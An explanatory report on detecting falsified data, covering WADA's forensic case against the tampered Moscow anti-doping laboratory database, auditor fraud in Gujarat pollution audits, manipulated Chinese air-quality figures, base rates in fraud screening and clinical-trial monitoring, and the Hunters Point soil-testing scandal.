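McLaren asked for the laboratory's server data and didn't get it. On 30 October 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the database covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. It contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had never confirmed or reported.

To pursue individual athletes, WADA also wanted the original database, the instrument files and the urine samples. Russia's Investigative Committee, a police agency under the president, had sealed the samples as evidence in a criminal case. In September 2018 WADA lifted RUSADA's suspension on condition that WADA receive authentic data by the end of the year. A first team arrived on 17 December but left without the data because the two sides couldn't agree on access.

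A second team worked in the laboratory from 10 to 17 January 2019 and took away over 23 terabytes of data, including the contents of the database server, a second server and 19 instrument computers. The Moscow Times' *WADA to Begin Assessing Russian Doping Data* (2019) reports that the data contained more than 1.5 million files, and that WADA built a virtual version of the laboratory to match the data with the instruments. In April a team collected 2,262 urine samples, each split between two bottles, according to WADA (2019).

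WADA took a forensic copy of the database server's disks, including the space the computer treats as empty. Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where the file is. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them, so an investigator can often recover them. An ordinary export of the database would have contained only what the laboratory's staff had left in it.

### Which copy was right?

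WADA's investigators compared every record of every sample in the two copies. Of 63,279 samples, 245 (0.4%) had different data in the two copies, and others were missing from the 2019 copy. Almost everything else matched. A statistical test of the whole database would have had little chance of detecting so few changes.

For the pentathlete's sample, most of the tables were identical in the two copies, but the three steroids were missing from the "found" table in the later one. The raw data file and PDF that WADA obtained in 2019 also showed clean urine. Christiane Ayotte, who runs an anti-doping laboratory in Montreal, redrew the charts from the raw data and found no sign of the steroids, although the amounts recorded in the earlier copy should have produced distinct peaks.

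The mismatch did not show which copy was false. RUSADA's witnesses argued that nobody could manipulate raw data files because the instruments generate them automatically. WADA's forensic experts had no technical means of telling whether a raw data file was genuine, so WADA's claim that someone had altered the files was an inference.

The recovered files were much better evidence. They included large parts of a database that someone had replaced on or around 8 January 2019, two days before WADA's team arrived. WADA's experts said that every time the two copies disagreed about a test result, the recovered tables supported the earlier copy.

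They also recovered backups from 6 and 9 January. The first matched the whistleblower's copy and the second matched the one WADA took away, so someone had made the changes between those dates. In a track and field athlete's sample from 2013, the ratio of testosterone to a related hormone fell from more than 4, a level that should trigger further investigation, to 2.3. A skater's confirmed result for furosemide, a banned diuretic, disappeared, as did a curler's confirmed hormone ratio of more than 7. The PDFs for the skater and curler showed signs of altered charts.

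### The planted messages

In August 2019 Russia's sports minister wrote to WADA about messages in the laboratory's internal forum. He said they showed that Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director who had exposed the doping scheme, and his colleague Timofey Sobolevsky had extorted money from athletes by threatening to manipulate their results.

WADA compared the more than 11,000 forum messages in the two copies. Three had different contents, ten were only in the 2019 copy, and 25 were only in the earlier one. The missing messages implicated Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who had run the laboratory's sample reception and was a witness against Rodchenkov in other cases.

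In the earlier copy, for example, Kudryavtsev wrote to Sobolevsky on 2 July 2013, "Tim, we will soon be giving it". In the 2019 copy, the message with the same number was a much longer one from Sobolevsky to Rodchenkov, describing a scheme to make samples look dirty so that athletes and trainers would pay them.

WADA's experts could show that someone had altered the three messages without relying on the whistleblower's copy:

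- The message numbers no longer followed the order of the times. Message 311 originally had a time of 10:59 am. The new version had a time of 3:36 pm, which put it after messages with higher numbers.
- The database's log had recorded the original texts. Someone had deleted this part of the log, but the experts recovered it.
- A longer replacement text didn't fit in the space that the original had occupied, so the database stored it in two pieces. The experts found no other messages split like this.

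The last clue resembles the calculation order in Gino's spreadsheet because in both cases the software recorded information about an edit, probably without the editor's knowledge. The experts used the order in which the database had written the data to date the changes to between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

WADA's compliance committee suggested, plausibly, that someone in Russia realised that positive results in the earlier copy would be missing from the new one, and planted the forged messages to put the blame on Rodchenkov. If so, the forger knew about the earlier copy but underestimated how much WADA could learn from it.

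### Changing the clock and erasing the evidence

RUSADA did not dispute that the laboratory's system administrator, Evgeniy Mochalov, carried out the following operations. The list comes from the arbitrators and leaves out some of WADA's allegations.

| Date | Clock set back to | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | 12 November 2015, then 11 August 2015 | Deleted at least 450 database backups, overwrote the empty space on the main disk, formatted the second disk, and deleted the commands from the logs |
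| 1–9 January 2019 | | Deleted 19,982 files and folders, including 9,298 lists of instrument runs and 500 PDFs dated 2012 to 2015 |
| 8 January | 23 May 2015 | Replaced the database with another version and deleted 632 database files |
| 9 January | | Deleted the databases for 2008 to 2011 |
| 10 January | | Deleted another 101 lists of runs and 137 PDFs |
| 16 January | 19 August 2015 | Formatted a disk on the second server, overwrote the empty space on another, and deleted the overwriting command from the logs |

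Setting the clock back, as the analyst at Chongqing Lummy did, made the changes appear to date from 2015. Three of the four false dates are from when Rodchenkov still ran the laboratory. On 8 January Mochalov tried to restore the correct date but typed it in the wrong format, so 08.01.2019 became 1 August.

The overwriting command filled the disk's empty space with zeros, which made the deleted files there unrecoverable. But he overwrote the database server's main disk in December, before the changes of early January, and the award mentions no later overwriting of that disk. This probably explains why WADA could still recover the database he replaced on 8 January.

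The last operation took place while WADA's team was in the building. The Russian side had warned that the second server might not restart if anyone removed its disks, and offered to transfer the contents to a new machine. WADA agreed on 14 January. Two days later Mochalov wiped data from the server, and nobody knows what was lost.

### Russia's defence

RUSADA said that Mochalov had been repairing an unstable system, and that his work hadn't changed any doping results from the relevant years. In a written statement, Mochalov said that a previous administrator had told him to set the clock back to 2015 if the system malfunctioned. He said he had deleted commands from the logs so that he wouldn't run them again by accident.

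The evidence contradicted much of this. Russian experts said he had deleted the 450 backups to free up space, but about 93% of the disk was already free. They described the January deletions as a yearly clean-up, but WADA found no trace of similar deletions in earlier years. RUSADA itself submitted a report by the Russian software company Kaspersky that found no signs that the databases were unstable.

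The arbitrators gave Mochalov's statement very little weight because WADA could not cross-examine him. On the eve of the hearing, RUSADA said he had severe pneumonia but provided no medical evidence. The arbitrators also found it implausible that anyone would do such extensive work on this data for innocent reasons without telling WADA, after the two sides had corresponded about the importance of preserving it. They considered this enough by itself to reject his explanations.

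The objections to the whistleblower's copy were more serious. RUSADA's forensic expert, Paul Wang, pointed out that WADA had provided no record of who made the copy or how they had stored it. WADA had also withheld some files to protect a confidential source, so RUSADA couldn't repeat the whole analysis. People had logged in to the database remotely hundreds of times up to June 2016. The Investigative Committee of Russia maintains that Rodchenkov and unidentified others altered the laboratory's database, and that the origin and validity of the whistleblower's copy are unproven.

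Deleted files on the laboratory's own server had the same contents as the copy given to WADA. Someone who had left the laboratory could have altered that copy before handing it over, but that wouldn't explain the deleted files. The last recorded remote access was on 9 June 2016, and the Investigative Committee secured the laboratory later that month, more than two years before the messages changed. When WADA's lawyer asked Wang how else the original messages could have got onto the server, Wang suggested that the whistleblower might have had access. The chairman told him there was no evidence of that, and Wang said he had no other explanation.

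The arbitrators avoided most of the dispute by first deciding what they could establish without the whistleblower's copy. Mochalov's operations and the three altered messages were enough to show manipulation. The copy matched the recovered originals of those three messages, and WADA had received it a year before anyone altered them. The arbitrators then relied on the copy for the ten added messages and the 25 missing ones. This order is persuasive because they checked the disputed copy against independent evidence before relying on it.

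### The ruling

WADA had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the case was more likely true than not. In December 2020 the arbitrators ruled that WADA had met this standard and the stricter Swiss standard that RUSADA wanted. They called the alterations "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen".

The arbitrators concluded that the changes were apparently made by or at the request of "the Russian authorities", since the laboratory was under the Investigative Committee's control, but they didn't identify who had given the orders. WADA did not accuse RUSADA of altering anything. RUSADA was still liable because it was obliged to ensure that WADA received authentic data, whoever tampered with them. Otherwise, a government could destroy the evidence without anyone being held responsible.

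WADA asked for four years of sanctions, and the arbitrators imposed two. During that time Russia couldn't host or bid for the Olympics, Paralympics or world championships, and its athletes had to compete in these events without their flag or anthem. RUSADA had to pay $1.27 million towards the investigation and a fine of up to $100,000. The arbitrators said longer sanctions would be disproportionate and that they wanted to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes. WADA (2021) replied that the award didn't fully explain the reduction and that the original proposal had been proportionate.

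RUSADA called Dmitry Kovalev, who had helped the Investigative Committee respond to WADA's findings, as a witness to the facts, though he also gave technical opinions. The Insider's *Olympic deception* later reported that he was a colonel in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. McLaren had found that the FSB took part in the doping cover-up. The Insider relies on leaked passport applications and on how other people had labelled Kovalev's number in their phones.

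If this is true, the arbitrators heard technical evidence from someone with an undisclosed conflict of interest. It would make little difference to the result, because they had already found him evasive and not credible. He had also argued that the forum messages were identical in every version of the database, but conceded under cross-examination that this was true only of the existing messages, not the deleted ones. The Insider's report doesn't show that he altered any data himself.

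### Athletes who challenged the data

The 2020 case was about whether Russia had handed over authentic data. To discipline an individual athlete, WADA also has to show that the original result was correct, which is harder.

The pentathlete's international federation cleared him in January 2024 because its panel considered the evidence insufficient, and WADA appealed. He argued that nobody knew who had made the whistleblower's copy, that someone could have altered it before October 2017, and that the laboratory was too corrupt and careless to trust. His federation added that there had been no second test and that it was too late to retest the urine.

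The Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that little was known about how the copy was made, but said the athlete had only speculated that someone had tampered with it. This answer would be weak by itself, since an athlete can hardly investigate an anonymous copy. But WADA had also checked the copy against positive results the laboratory had officially reported and the results of WADA's own assessments of the laboratory. WADA said the deleted entries for this sample had left traces in the laboratory's data too.

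The arbitrators also distinguished dishonesty from incompetence, because the laboratory needed accurate screening to know which samples to hide. The athlete suggested that a teammate's sample had contaminated his. This is unlikely, because his sample contained 16 nanograms of one steroid per millilitre and the teammate's contained only 2.6.

Like earlier panels, they concluded that the whistleblower's copy was authentic and reliable. They also concluded that it might not be enough to prove a violation without other evidence, which here included the emails from August 2014.

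### What made the comparison possible

Detecting the alterations depended most on WADA having a copy that nobody in Moscow could change. WADA didn't need a complete record of where the copy came from, but it had to receive the copy before the alterations and have some way of checking it. A documented copy, made routinely and stored by a neutral party, would have avoided years of argument about its origins. Logs of AI tests held outside the developer's control would offer similar protection against undetected changes.

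A forger who wanted to hide one positive result completely would have to change the screening entry, the log, the raw data file, the PDF and any backups, as well as emails on other people's computers, and could make a mistake in any of them. But agreement between records is weak evidence that they are genuine if one person can edit all of them. The pentathlete's raw data and PDF agreed with each other in 2019, and WADA believes both were false.

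Retesting the urine can sometimes answer questions that the files can't. But the samples had spent years in the same laboratory, and WADA says the Russian scheme included swapping urine so that retests wouldn't expose false negatives. The arbitrators concluded that the deletions made it impossible ever to know how many athletes escaped detection.

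## Pollution readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat

A factory is easier to check than the stored urine samples in Moscow, because a second team can measure its smoke and waste water again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) arranged such repeat measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They found that private auditors were reporting pollution just below the legal limit at many factories that actually exceeded it.

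### Auditors whom the factories paid

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the original system the factory chose and paid the auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but it considered the audits too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

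Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Annie Dookhan's workload was suspicious for a similar reason, except that she was short of time rather than money.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

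- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

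The remaining plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise repeat measurements at some of these plants. The auditors there didn't know anyone might check them, so comparing their readings with the repeat measurements shows how they normally behaved.

### What the second team found

The legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney gas, was 150 mg per cubic metre. At plants under the old system, the two sets of readings looked like this:

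| Particulates (mg/m³) | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Under 112.5 | 20% | 22% |
| 112.5 to 150 | 73% | 19% |
| Over 150 | 7% | 59% |

The share of very clean readings is almost the same in both columns. But 59% of plants were over the limit when the colleges measured them, and the auditors put most of the excess into the band just below it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a narrow pass attracts less attention than a wide one. (The published figures imply about 74 plants, which the researchers chose partly because their auditors also worked under the new system, so the exact percentages may not hold for every plant.)

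The pattern was similar for other pollutants. Across all eight the study compared, 56% of repeat measurements met the limit, and the auditors' pass rate was 29 percentage points higher. Of those 29 points, 27 came from the auditors reporting more readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

### How to test for clustering

A checker who has only the reported numbers can still look for an unnatural pile-up at the limit. She counts the results in narrow bands on each side, draws a smooth curve through the bands further away, and compares the bands next to the limit with the curve. Here is an invented set of 296 readings with a limit of 150:

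| Reading | Smooth curve | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 110–120 | 44 | 46 |
| 120–130 | 42 | 41 |
| 130–140 | 40 | 39 |
| **140–150** | **38** | **62** |
| **150–160** | **36** | **12** |
| 160–170 | 34 | 35 |
| 170–180 | 32 | 30 |
| 180–190 | 30 | 31 |

The band just below the limit has 24 more readings than the curve predicts, and the band just above has 24 fewer, as though someone had changed 24 narrow failures into passes. Of the 74 readings within 10 mg of the limit, the curve predicts about 38 passes, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. There were 62, which is 5.6 standard deviations above the prediction. The probability of an excess this large by chance is far below one in a million.

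Economists generally use the version McCrary published in 2008, which fits a separate curve on each side of the limit and measures the gap between their heights there. It works for any score with a cut-off that matters, potentially including the capability thresholds in AI rules, but it needs many results close to the cut-off.

### Factories that aim just below the limit

Readings can cluster just below the limit without anyone falsifying them. Cleaning up pollution costs money, so a sensible factory owner may do just enough to pass. Or the regulator may have set the limit at a level that most factories could narrowly meet.

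However, a plant that honestly aims below the limit should produce a hump of readings there, without a sudden drop at the limit. Suppose a plant aims for 135 mg and its emissions vary around that with a standard deviation of 15. It will exceed the limit of 150 about 16% of the time, and readings near 149 will be only slightly more common than readings near 151. No plant controls its boiler well enough to produce many 149s and hardly any 151s. A sharp drop at 150 suggests that whether or how someone reported a reading depended on which side of the limit it fell.

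The drop doesn't show what that person did. An auditor could produce it by changing 153 to 148, or by testing into compliance, which means measuring again after every failure and reporting the first pass.

The colleges' repeat measurements give more direct evidence. If the factories had been running just below the limit, the colleges' readings should have clustered there too, but only 19% were in that band, compared with 73% of the auditors'. Random variation over ten days could easily make two readings at one plant differ, but it wouldn't make the second reading so much higher on average.

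Another possible explanation is that factories deceived honest auditors. Factories knew the dates of the audits but not of the repeat visits, so they could have run their filters properly for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. Companies do sometimes seem to behave this way. In *Under the Spotlight Pollution Dynamics Around Corporate Site Visits*, Wei, Xue and Zhang found drops in pollution closely timed to outsiders' visits.

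But factories under the new system also knew the audit dates, and they had more reason to prepare because a bad reading was more likely to reach the regulator. Yet their auditors reported much more pollution. Factories may have lowered some readings by polluting less on audit days, but that can't explain the difference.

### When honest reports paid better

The new system cut false passes by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5, but didn't eliminate them. For particulates, 39% of the auditors' readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

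Better auditors might have joined the new system, but 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The same firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules. This makes it hard to blame a few dishonest firms for the old results, and suggests that most of the problem was who paid them and whether anyone checked. (When the researchers also adjusted for the repeat measurements, the estimate within firms pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant.)

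The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The accuracy bonus may have mattered, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The rechecks may have mattered too, since there is tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after the colleges had rechecked one of their other clients. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor can take higher pay and still report false readings if nobody checks them, and checks do less good if factories can still hire the most lenient auditor.

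The random checks have the same advantage as double-blind test samples. They can also catch fabrication without repeating most of the readings. If an auditor invents ten readings, a random check of 20% of all readings has an 89% chance of including at least one of the invented ones.

The factories also responded by cutting their average pollution, mainly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants, which face the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

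Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the evaluation. India's national audit rules now also include random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

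### Blue-sky days in China

Repeat measurements weren't available for most Chinese cities in the 2000s, so researchers had to rely on the clustering test. From 2000, major cities published a daily air pollution index using data they supplied themselves, and a day that scored 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". Local officials' evaluations depended partly on the number of such days. From 2003 a city needed 80% blue-sky days to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 it needed 85%.

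*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (2012) examined 37 large cities and found a significant jump at 100, which was bigger after 2003. Ghanem and Zhang (2013) improved on this in *Effortless Perfection* by obtaining confidential figures for the pollutants behind the index. Those figures matter because the index itself can create a jump. For sulphur dioxide, each index point covered about 2 micrograms per cubic metre below 100 but about 6 above it. A city with unmanipulated data would therefore have about three times as many days per point just above 100 as just below, which could hide some manipulation.

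They tested concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which caused most of the days that missed the target. Of 111 cities, 61 had a suspicious drop at the cut-off, compared with about six expected by chance. The other two pollutants, which seldom caused a city to miss a blue-sky day, showed no such pattern, which is good evidence against a general effect of the instruments or the weather.

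City governments could also reduce pollution, for example by closing factories for a few days. Ghanem and Zhang accept that this could cause clustering, but argue that no city can control its air precisely enough to cause a sharp drop. A city could produce one by discarding the worst hours of readings and blaming faulty equipment, because a daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of data.

Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated, in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, that between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were manipulated.

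All of these estimates concern days near the cut-off. If a city subtracts the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution shifts down without clustering below the limit, so the clustering test does not detect the change.

### After the monitors became automatic

Between 2012 and 2014, China connected its monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time. Local officials had previously collected the data and passed them on without outside validation. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reports from 654 stations before and after the change.

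Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no change, so the air hadn't suddenly become dirtier. The method of measuring PM10 was the same as before. The new system required at least 20 hours of readings a day, but the rise also appeared at stations that had few gaps in their earlier data. At one station in Zhuzhou, reported levels had hovered around 11 micrograms before automation and were several times higher afterwards.

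The clustering at the blue-sky cut-off also disappeared. Greenstone and colleagues tested seven cut-offs in the new data and found no jump at any of them.

Their results suggest the clustering test had detected only part of the problem. Taking 20 micrograms off one day in ten, to get it under the threshold, would lower a city's average by only 2 micrograms. A gap of 35 means officials were probably under-reporting on many ordinary days too. The gap varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 with enough data to analyse separately, 33 had a statistically significant increase.

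Researchers disagree about whether automation ended the misreporting. *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* used Benford's law to compare official figures with those from a monitor at the US embassy. The official data fitted the law poorly until the end of 2012 and closely from 2013, while the fit of the embassy data didn't change. But *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) compared hourly readings from official and American monitors in five cities between 2015 and 2017, and found that the official stations still reported too little pollution, relative to the American ones, when the air was bad.

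Two accurate monitors in different parts of a city can give different readings, so the second result isn't conclusive. Still, comparing monitors is a more direct test than Benford's law, which can miss some simple kinds of cheating. If a set of numbers fits the law, it will still fit after someone reduces every number by a fifth.

Automation also can't prevent tampering with the air that reaches the sensor. In 2016 China made it a crime to manipulate air-quality data after scandals in which environmental officials had tampered with readings and equipment. Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016) gives the example of putting filters on the monitors. A monitor with a filter over its intake measures the filtered air correctly and sends the unaltered reading straight to Beijing. To catch this, someone has to inspect the monitor or compare its readings with those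 from another one nearby.

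## False positives and base rates in screening submitted data

Most of the 61 Chinese cities that failed the blue-sky clustering test were probably misreporting, since only about six would have failed by chance. The flags were this reliable because misreporting was very common. If nearly all submissions are honest, a test with the same error rate will mostly flag honest ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

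Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 submissions, of which 20 (2%) are bad. Its test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 49 of the 980 honest submissions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags, or about 25%, are right, so a flag is not proof. The test is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that a submission is bad from 2% to 25%.

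Likelihood ratios give the same answer. A flag is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable for a bad submission as for an honest one. The odds that a submission is bad are 20 to 980 before the test, and multiplying by 16 gives 320 to 980, or 16 to 49.

Suppose the regulator applies a second, equally accurate test to the 65 flagged submissions, and that its errors are independent of the first test's. It flags about 13 of the 16 bad submissions and 2.5 of the 49 honest ones, so about 84% of the submissions that fail both tests are bad. But requiring a submission to fail both tests means that seven of the 20 bad ones go undetected instead of four.

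Two tests of the same data are rarely independent. Suppose half of the 49 honest submissions that failed the first test did so because their instruments round readings, and that rounding also triggers the second test. Then about 26 honest submissions fail both tests, and only a third of the submissions flagged by both are flagged correctly. Critics of Carlisle's method made a similar point about correlated rows in a baseline table. A check of the file's metadata or a leftover sample is more likely to be independent, because rounding doesn't change the date on a file.

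Specificity can also fall sharply when honest data are unusual. *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* simulated a test that compares the scatter of results in a trial's two groups. In honest trials with 20 patients per group, specificity was about 93% when the drug did nothing. It fell to 69% when the drug had a large effect in half the patients, because a drug that helps only some people spreads out their results. At that specificity, the regulator in the example would flag about 300 honest submissions, and only 5% of its flags would be right.

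### How common are bad submissions?

The 2% was an assumption, and the real figure is very hard to find. Researchers have tried surveys, retraction counts and audits, which measure different things.

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* describes a survey of 6,813 academics in the Netherlands, which estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified data. The survey used randomised response to protect people who confess. In one version, each person secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one, "no" on a six, and truthfully otherwise. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but the prevalence can still be estimated from the share of "yes" answers. If 4.3% of people have fabricated data, about 19.5% should answer "yes", compared with 16.7% if nobody has.

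Earlier surveys gave lower figures. Crone cites a 2009 analysis in which 1.97% of scientists admitted misconduct and 14.7% said they knew someone who had committed it. The higher figure may be no closer to the truth, because many people may know the same offender. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* warns that answers to questions about sensitive behaviour may be invalid for several reasons, including respondents' wish to look good.

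Surveys also count researchers rather than submissions. If 4% of researchers fabricate one paper each in three years, and the average researcher publishes ten in that time, only 0.4% of papers are fabricated.

Retraction counts include only papers that someone noticed, investigated and persuaded a journal to withdraw. Crone cites a rate of 0.82 misconduct retractions per 10,000 psychology articles, which is surely far too low as an estimate of fabrication. Audits examine the submissions themselves. Carlisle's audit classed 26% of trials as "zombies", but the trials he audited included some he had picked out as suspicious.

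The choice between these figures matters enormously. Here is what the regulator's test would achieve with each of them:

| Source of the base rate | Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology retractions for misconduct | 0.0082% | 0.1% |
| The example above | 2% | 25% |
| Dutch researchers who fabricated data | 4.3% | 42% |
| Zombie trials in Carlisle's audit | 26% | 85% |

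Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, say the true incidence of fraud in trials is difficult to estimate. A regulator could estimate its own base rate by choosing submissions at random and investigating each one thoroughly. This would be expensive, because with a base rate of 2%, investigating 200 submissions would find only about four bad ones.

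### Running many tests

If an honest submission has a 5% chance of failing one test, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent tests. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that each test flags only 0.25% of honest submissions. This keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%, but it lets more bad submissions through.

Statisticians face this problem in **central monitoring**, when they look for a hospital, or centre, whose data differ from those of the other centres in a large clinical trial. In *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure, effectively applied to empirical trial data*, van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues (2017) proposed running seven analyses that each flag about 10% of centres, and investigating only centres with three or more flags. If the analyses were independent, 52% of honest centres would get at least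 one flag, but only 2.6% would get three or more. Overlap between the analyses would raise the second figure.

Another solution is to combine all of a centre's results into one score. Fronc and colleagues describe one based on the geometric mean of the centre's p-values, with weights to allow for correlated tests. With equal weights, for example, p-values of 0.01 and 1 combine to 0.1. One very low p-value therefore has less influence if the others are unremarkable.

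### Trials with known fraud

We can measure how well such methods work on a few trials where investigators established which centres had faked data. In one, a stroke-prevention trial with 7,040 patients at 60 centres, a centre with 438 patients had enrolled mostly real stroke patients but never given them the trial drugs.

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, reanalysed the trial's database. The analyst didn't know which centre was fraudulent or what it had done. The software ran 838 tests on each centre, so a 5% threshold for each test would have produced about 42 false alarms at a typical honest centre. It combined the results into one score and flagged centres whose overall p-value was below 0.05.

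The screening flagged five centres. One was the fraudulent centre, where blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little and staff had reported only serious side effects. The most unusual centre was innocent; its patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere, which explained all its odd results. The other three were only slightly over the threshold, and chance alone would flag about three honest centres out of 59. If those three were honest, one of the five flags was correct.

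The software could have flagged the fraudulent centre by May 1991, about a year before the trial's staff made a detailed statistical assessment of it. This is encouraging, but the analysis used data that staff had already cleaned, and several of the researchers worked for CluePoints, which sells this kind of software.

In another trial, 9 of 109 centres had fabricated data. Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues (2013) used that trial to build five risk scores in *Central statistical monitoring*. A randomly chosen fraudulent centre would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one 90% to 95% of the time. This probably overstates the scores' accuracy, because the researchers built and tested them on the same nine frauds. They then tried the scores on a second trial that contained no fabrication. One score flagged only 2 of 180 centres, a specificity of 99%, but both flags were wrong because the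 base rate was zero.

*Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports on monitoring methods. Of the 21 that assessed a method's performance, nine had no information on whether the flagged centres had real problems. One study that had this information used fake data that physicians helped to create, and in the best of its four scenarios, 3 of the 11 flags were correct. In another, the method found one of three fake centres and wrongly flagged one of 19 honest ones. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider use.

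Their review also includes a controlled study that shows how a high base rate can make a weak test look good. Monitors visited 42 centres that had triggered warnings and found at least one serious problem at 37 of them (88%). They also visited 42 centres with few or no warnings and found serious problems at 34 (81%), so the warnings did little to identify which centres had serious problems.

A simulation by Niangoran, Journot and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection*, shows the trade-off between catching bad centres and sparing honest ones. They created trials with ten centres of 50 patients each and shifted the average measurement at one centre. This is how often four methods detected that centre:

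| Method | 10% shift | 20% shift | 30% shift | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 69% | 90% | 98% | At most 45% |
| Hatayama | 61% | 73% | 87% | At most 45% |
| Distance | 24% | 52% | 83% | Over 90% |
| Desmet | 7% | 26% | 54% | Over 90% |

With a specificity of 45%, a method would flag about five of the nine normal centres in every trial. All four methods caught at least 95% of shifts of 50% or more, but the two with good specificity usually missed a 10% shift. A forger who makes modest changes therefore has a good chance of escaping detection unless the monitor accepts many false alarms.

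### Two reviews of the same soil data

Two government bodies screened the same soil test data from the Hunters Point shipyard in San Francisco and reached very different totals. The Navy had once used the shipyard to decontaminate ships from atomic weapons tests. It hired an engineering firm, Tetra Tech EC, to test the soil for radioactivity and remove any that was contaminated so the city could redevelop the land.

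In 2012 the Navy found discrepancies in the firm's soil samples. Two of the firm's supervisors later admitted falsification and received eight-month prison sentences. Whistleblowers said the firm had told them to replace potentially contaminated samples with clean soil (Mission Local, 2026).

The Navy then reviewed the firm's other data. U.S. Navy's *Hunters Point Naval Shipyard Radiological Data Evaluation* (2018) describes statistical tests, checks on whether results made sense, and comparisons with the workers' allegations. EPA (2017), the US Environmental Protection Agency, reviewed the results for two parcels of land with two California agencies. These are the shares of soil areas, or survey units, that each side considered suspect enough to resample:

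| | Navy | EPA and state agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel B | 15% | 90% |
| Parcel G | 49% | 97% |

Some of the signs were specific. Workers were supposed to scan the soil and take extra samples where the radiation readings were highest, so these samples should have been more radioactive than those from random spots, but in a few trenches they were less radioactive. EPA also examined 43 trench areas in Parcel G that the Navy had not marked for resampling. In a third of them, the readings varied so little that EPA concluded workers had not followed the plan's requirement to take them in different places.

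Much of the gap between the totals comes from what each agency counted. U.S. Navy's *An EPA Memo, dated 29 Dec. 2017, provided an evaluation of findings* (2018) explains that the Navy counted only signs of potential falsification, while EPA also counted poor quality control. This fits the especially large gap in Parcel B, where EPA saw fewer signs of deliberate falsification but more poor-quality data. A quarter of the trench reports there lacked radiation readings.

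EPA also told its reviewers to assume the "worst case reasonable explanation" when a record could be explained in several ways, and to resample a whole unit if any part of the work looked falsified. Such rules will catch some honest work. They make sense for deciding whether the records prove the soil is clean, but they would be unfair as a test of whether someone committed fraud.

EPA found no apparent wrongdoing in 4 of Parcel G's 63 trench areas, but it didn't trust those data either, because many of the same staff had worked across the parcel. The high base rate supports this caution. If half of all units are bad and a test has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 17% of the units that pass are bad.

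### The contractor's defence and the retests

Tetra Tech's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2020) blamed two "rogue employees" for a limited number of false samples. It said that an earlier investigation had found no anomalous samples from Parcel G, and that neither man had admitted to falsifying any there. Tetra Tech accused EPA of working backwards from its conclusion under political pressure, and complained that competitors had reviewed Tetra Tech's data and never finalised their report. The company wanted the Navy to drill through the asphalt for soil samples instead of digging up the parcel. The Navy had estimated that redoing work across the site would cost $100 million to $300 million.

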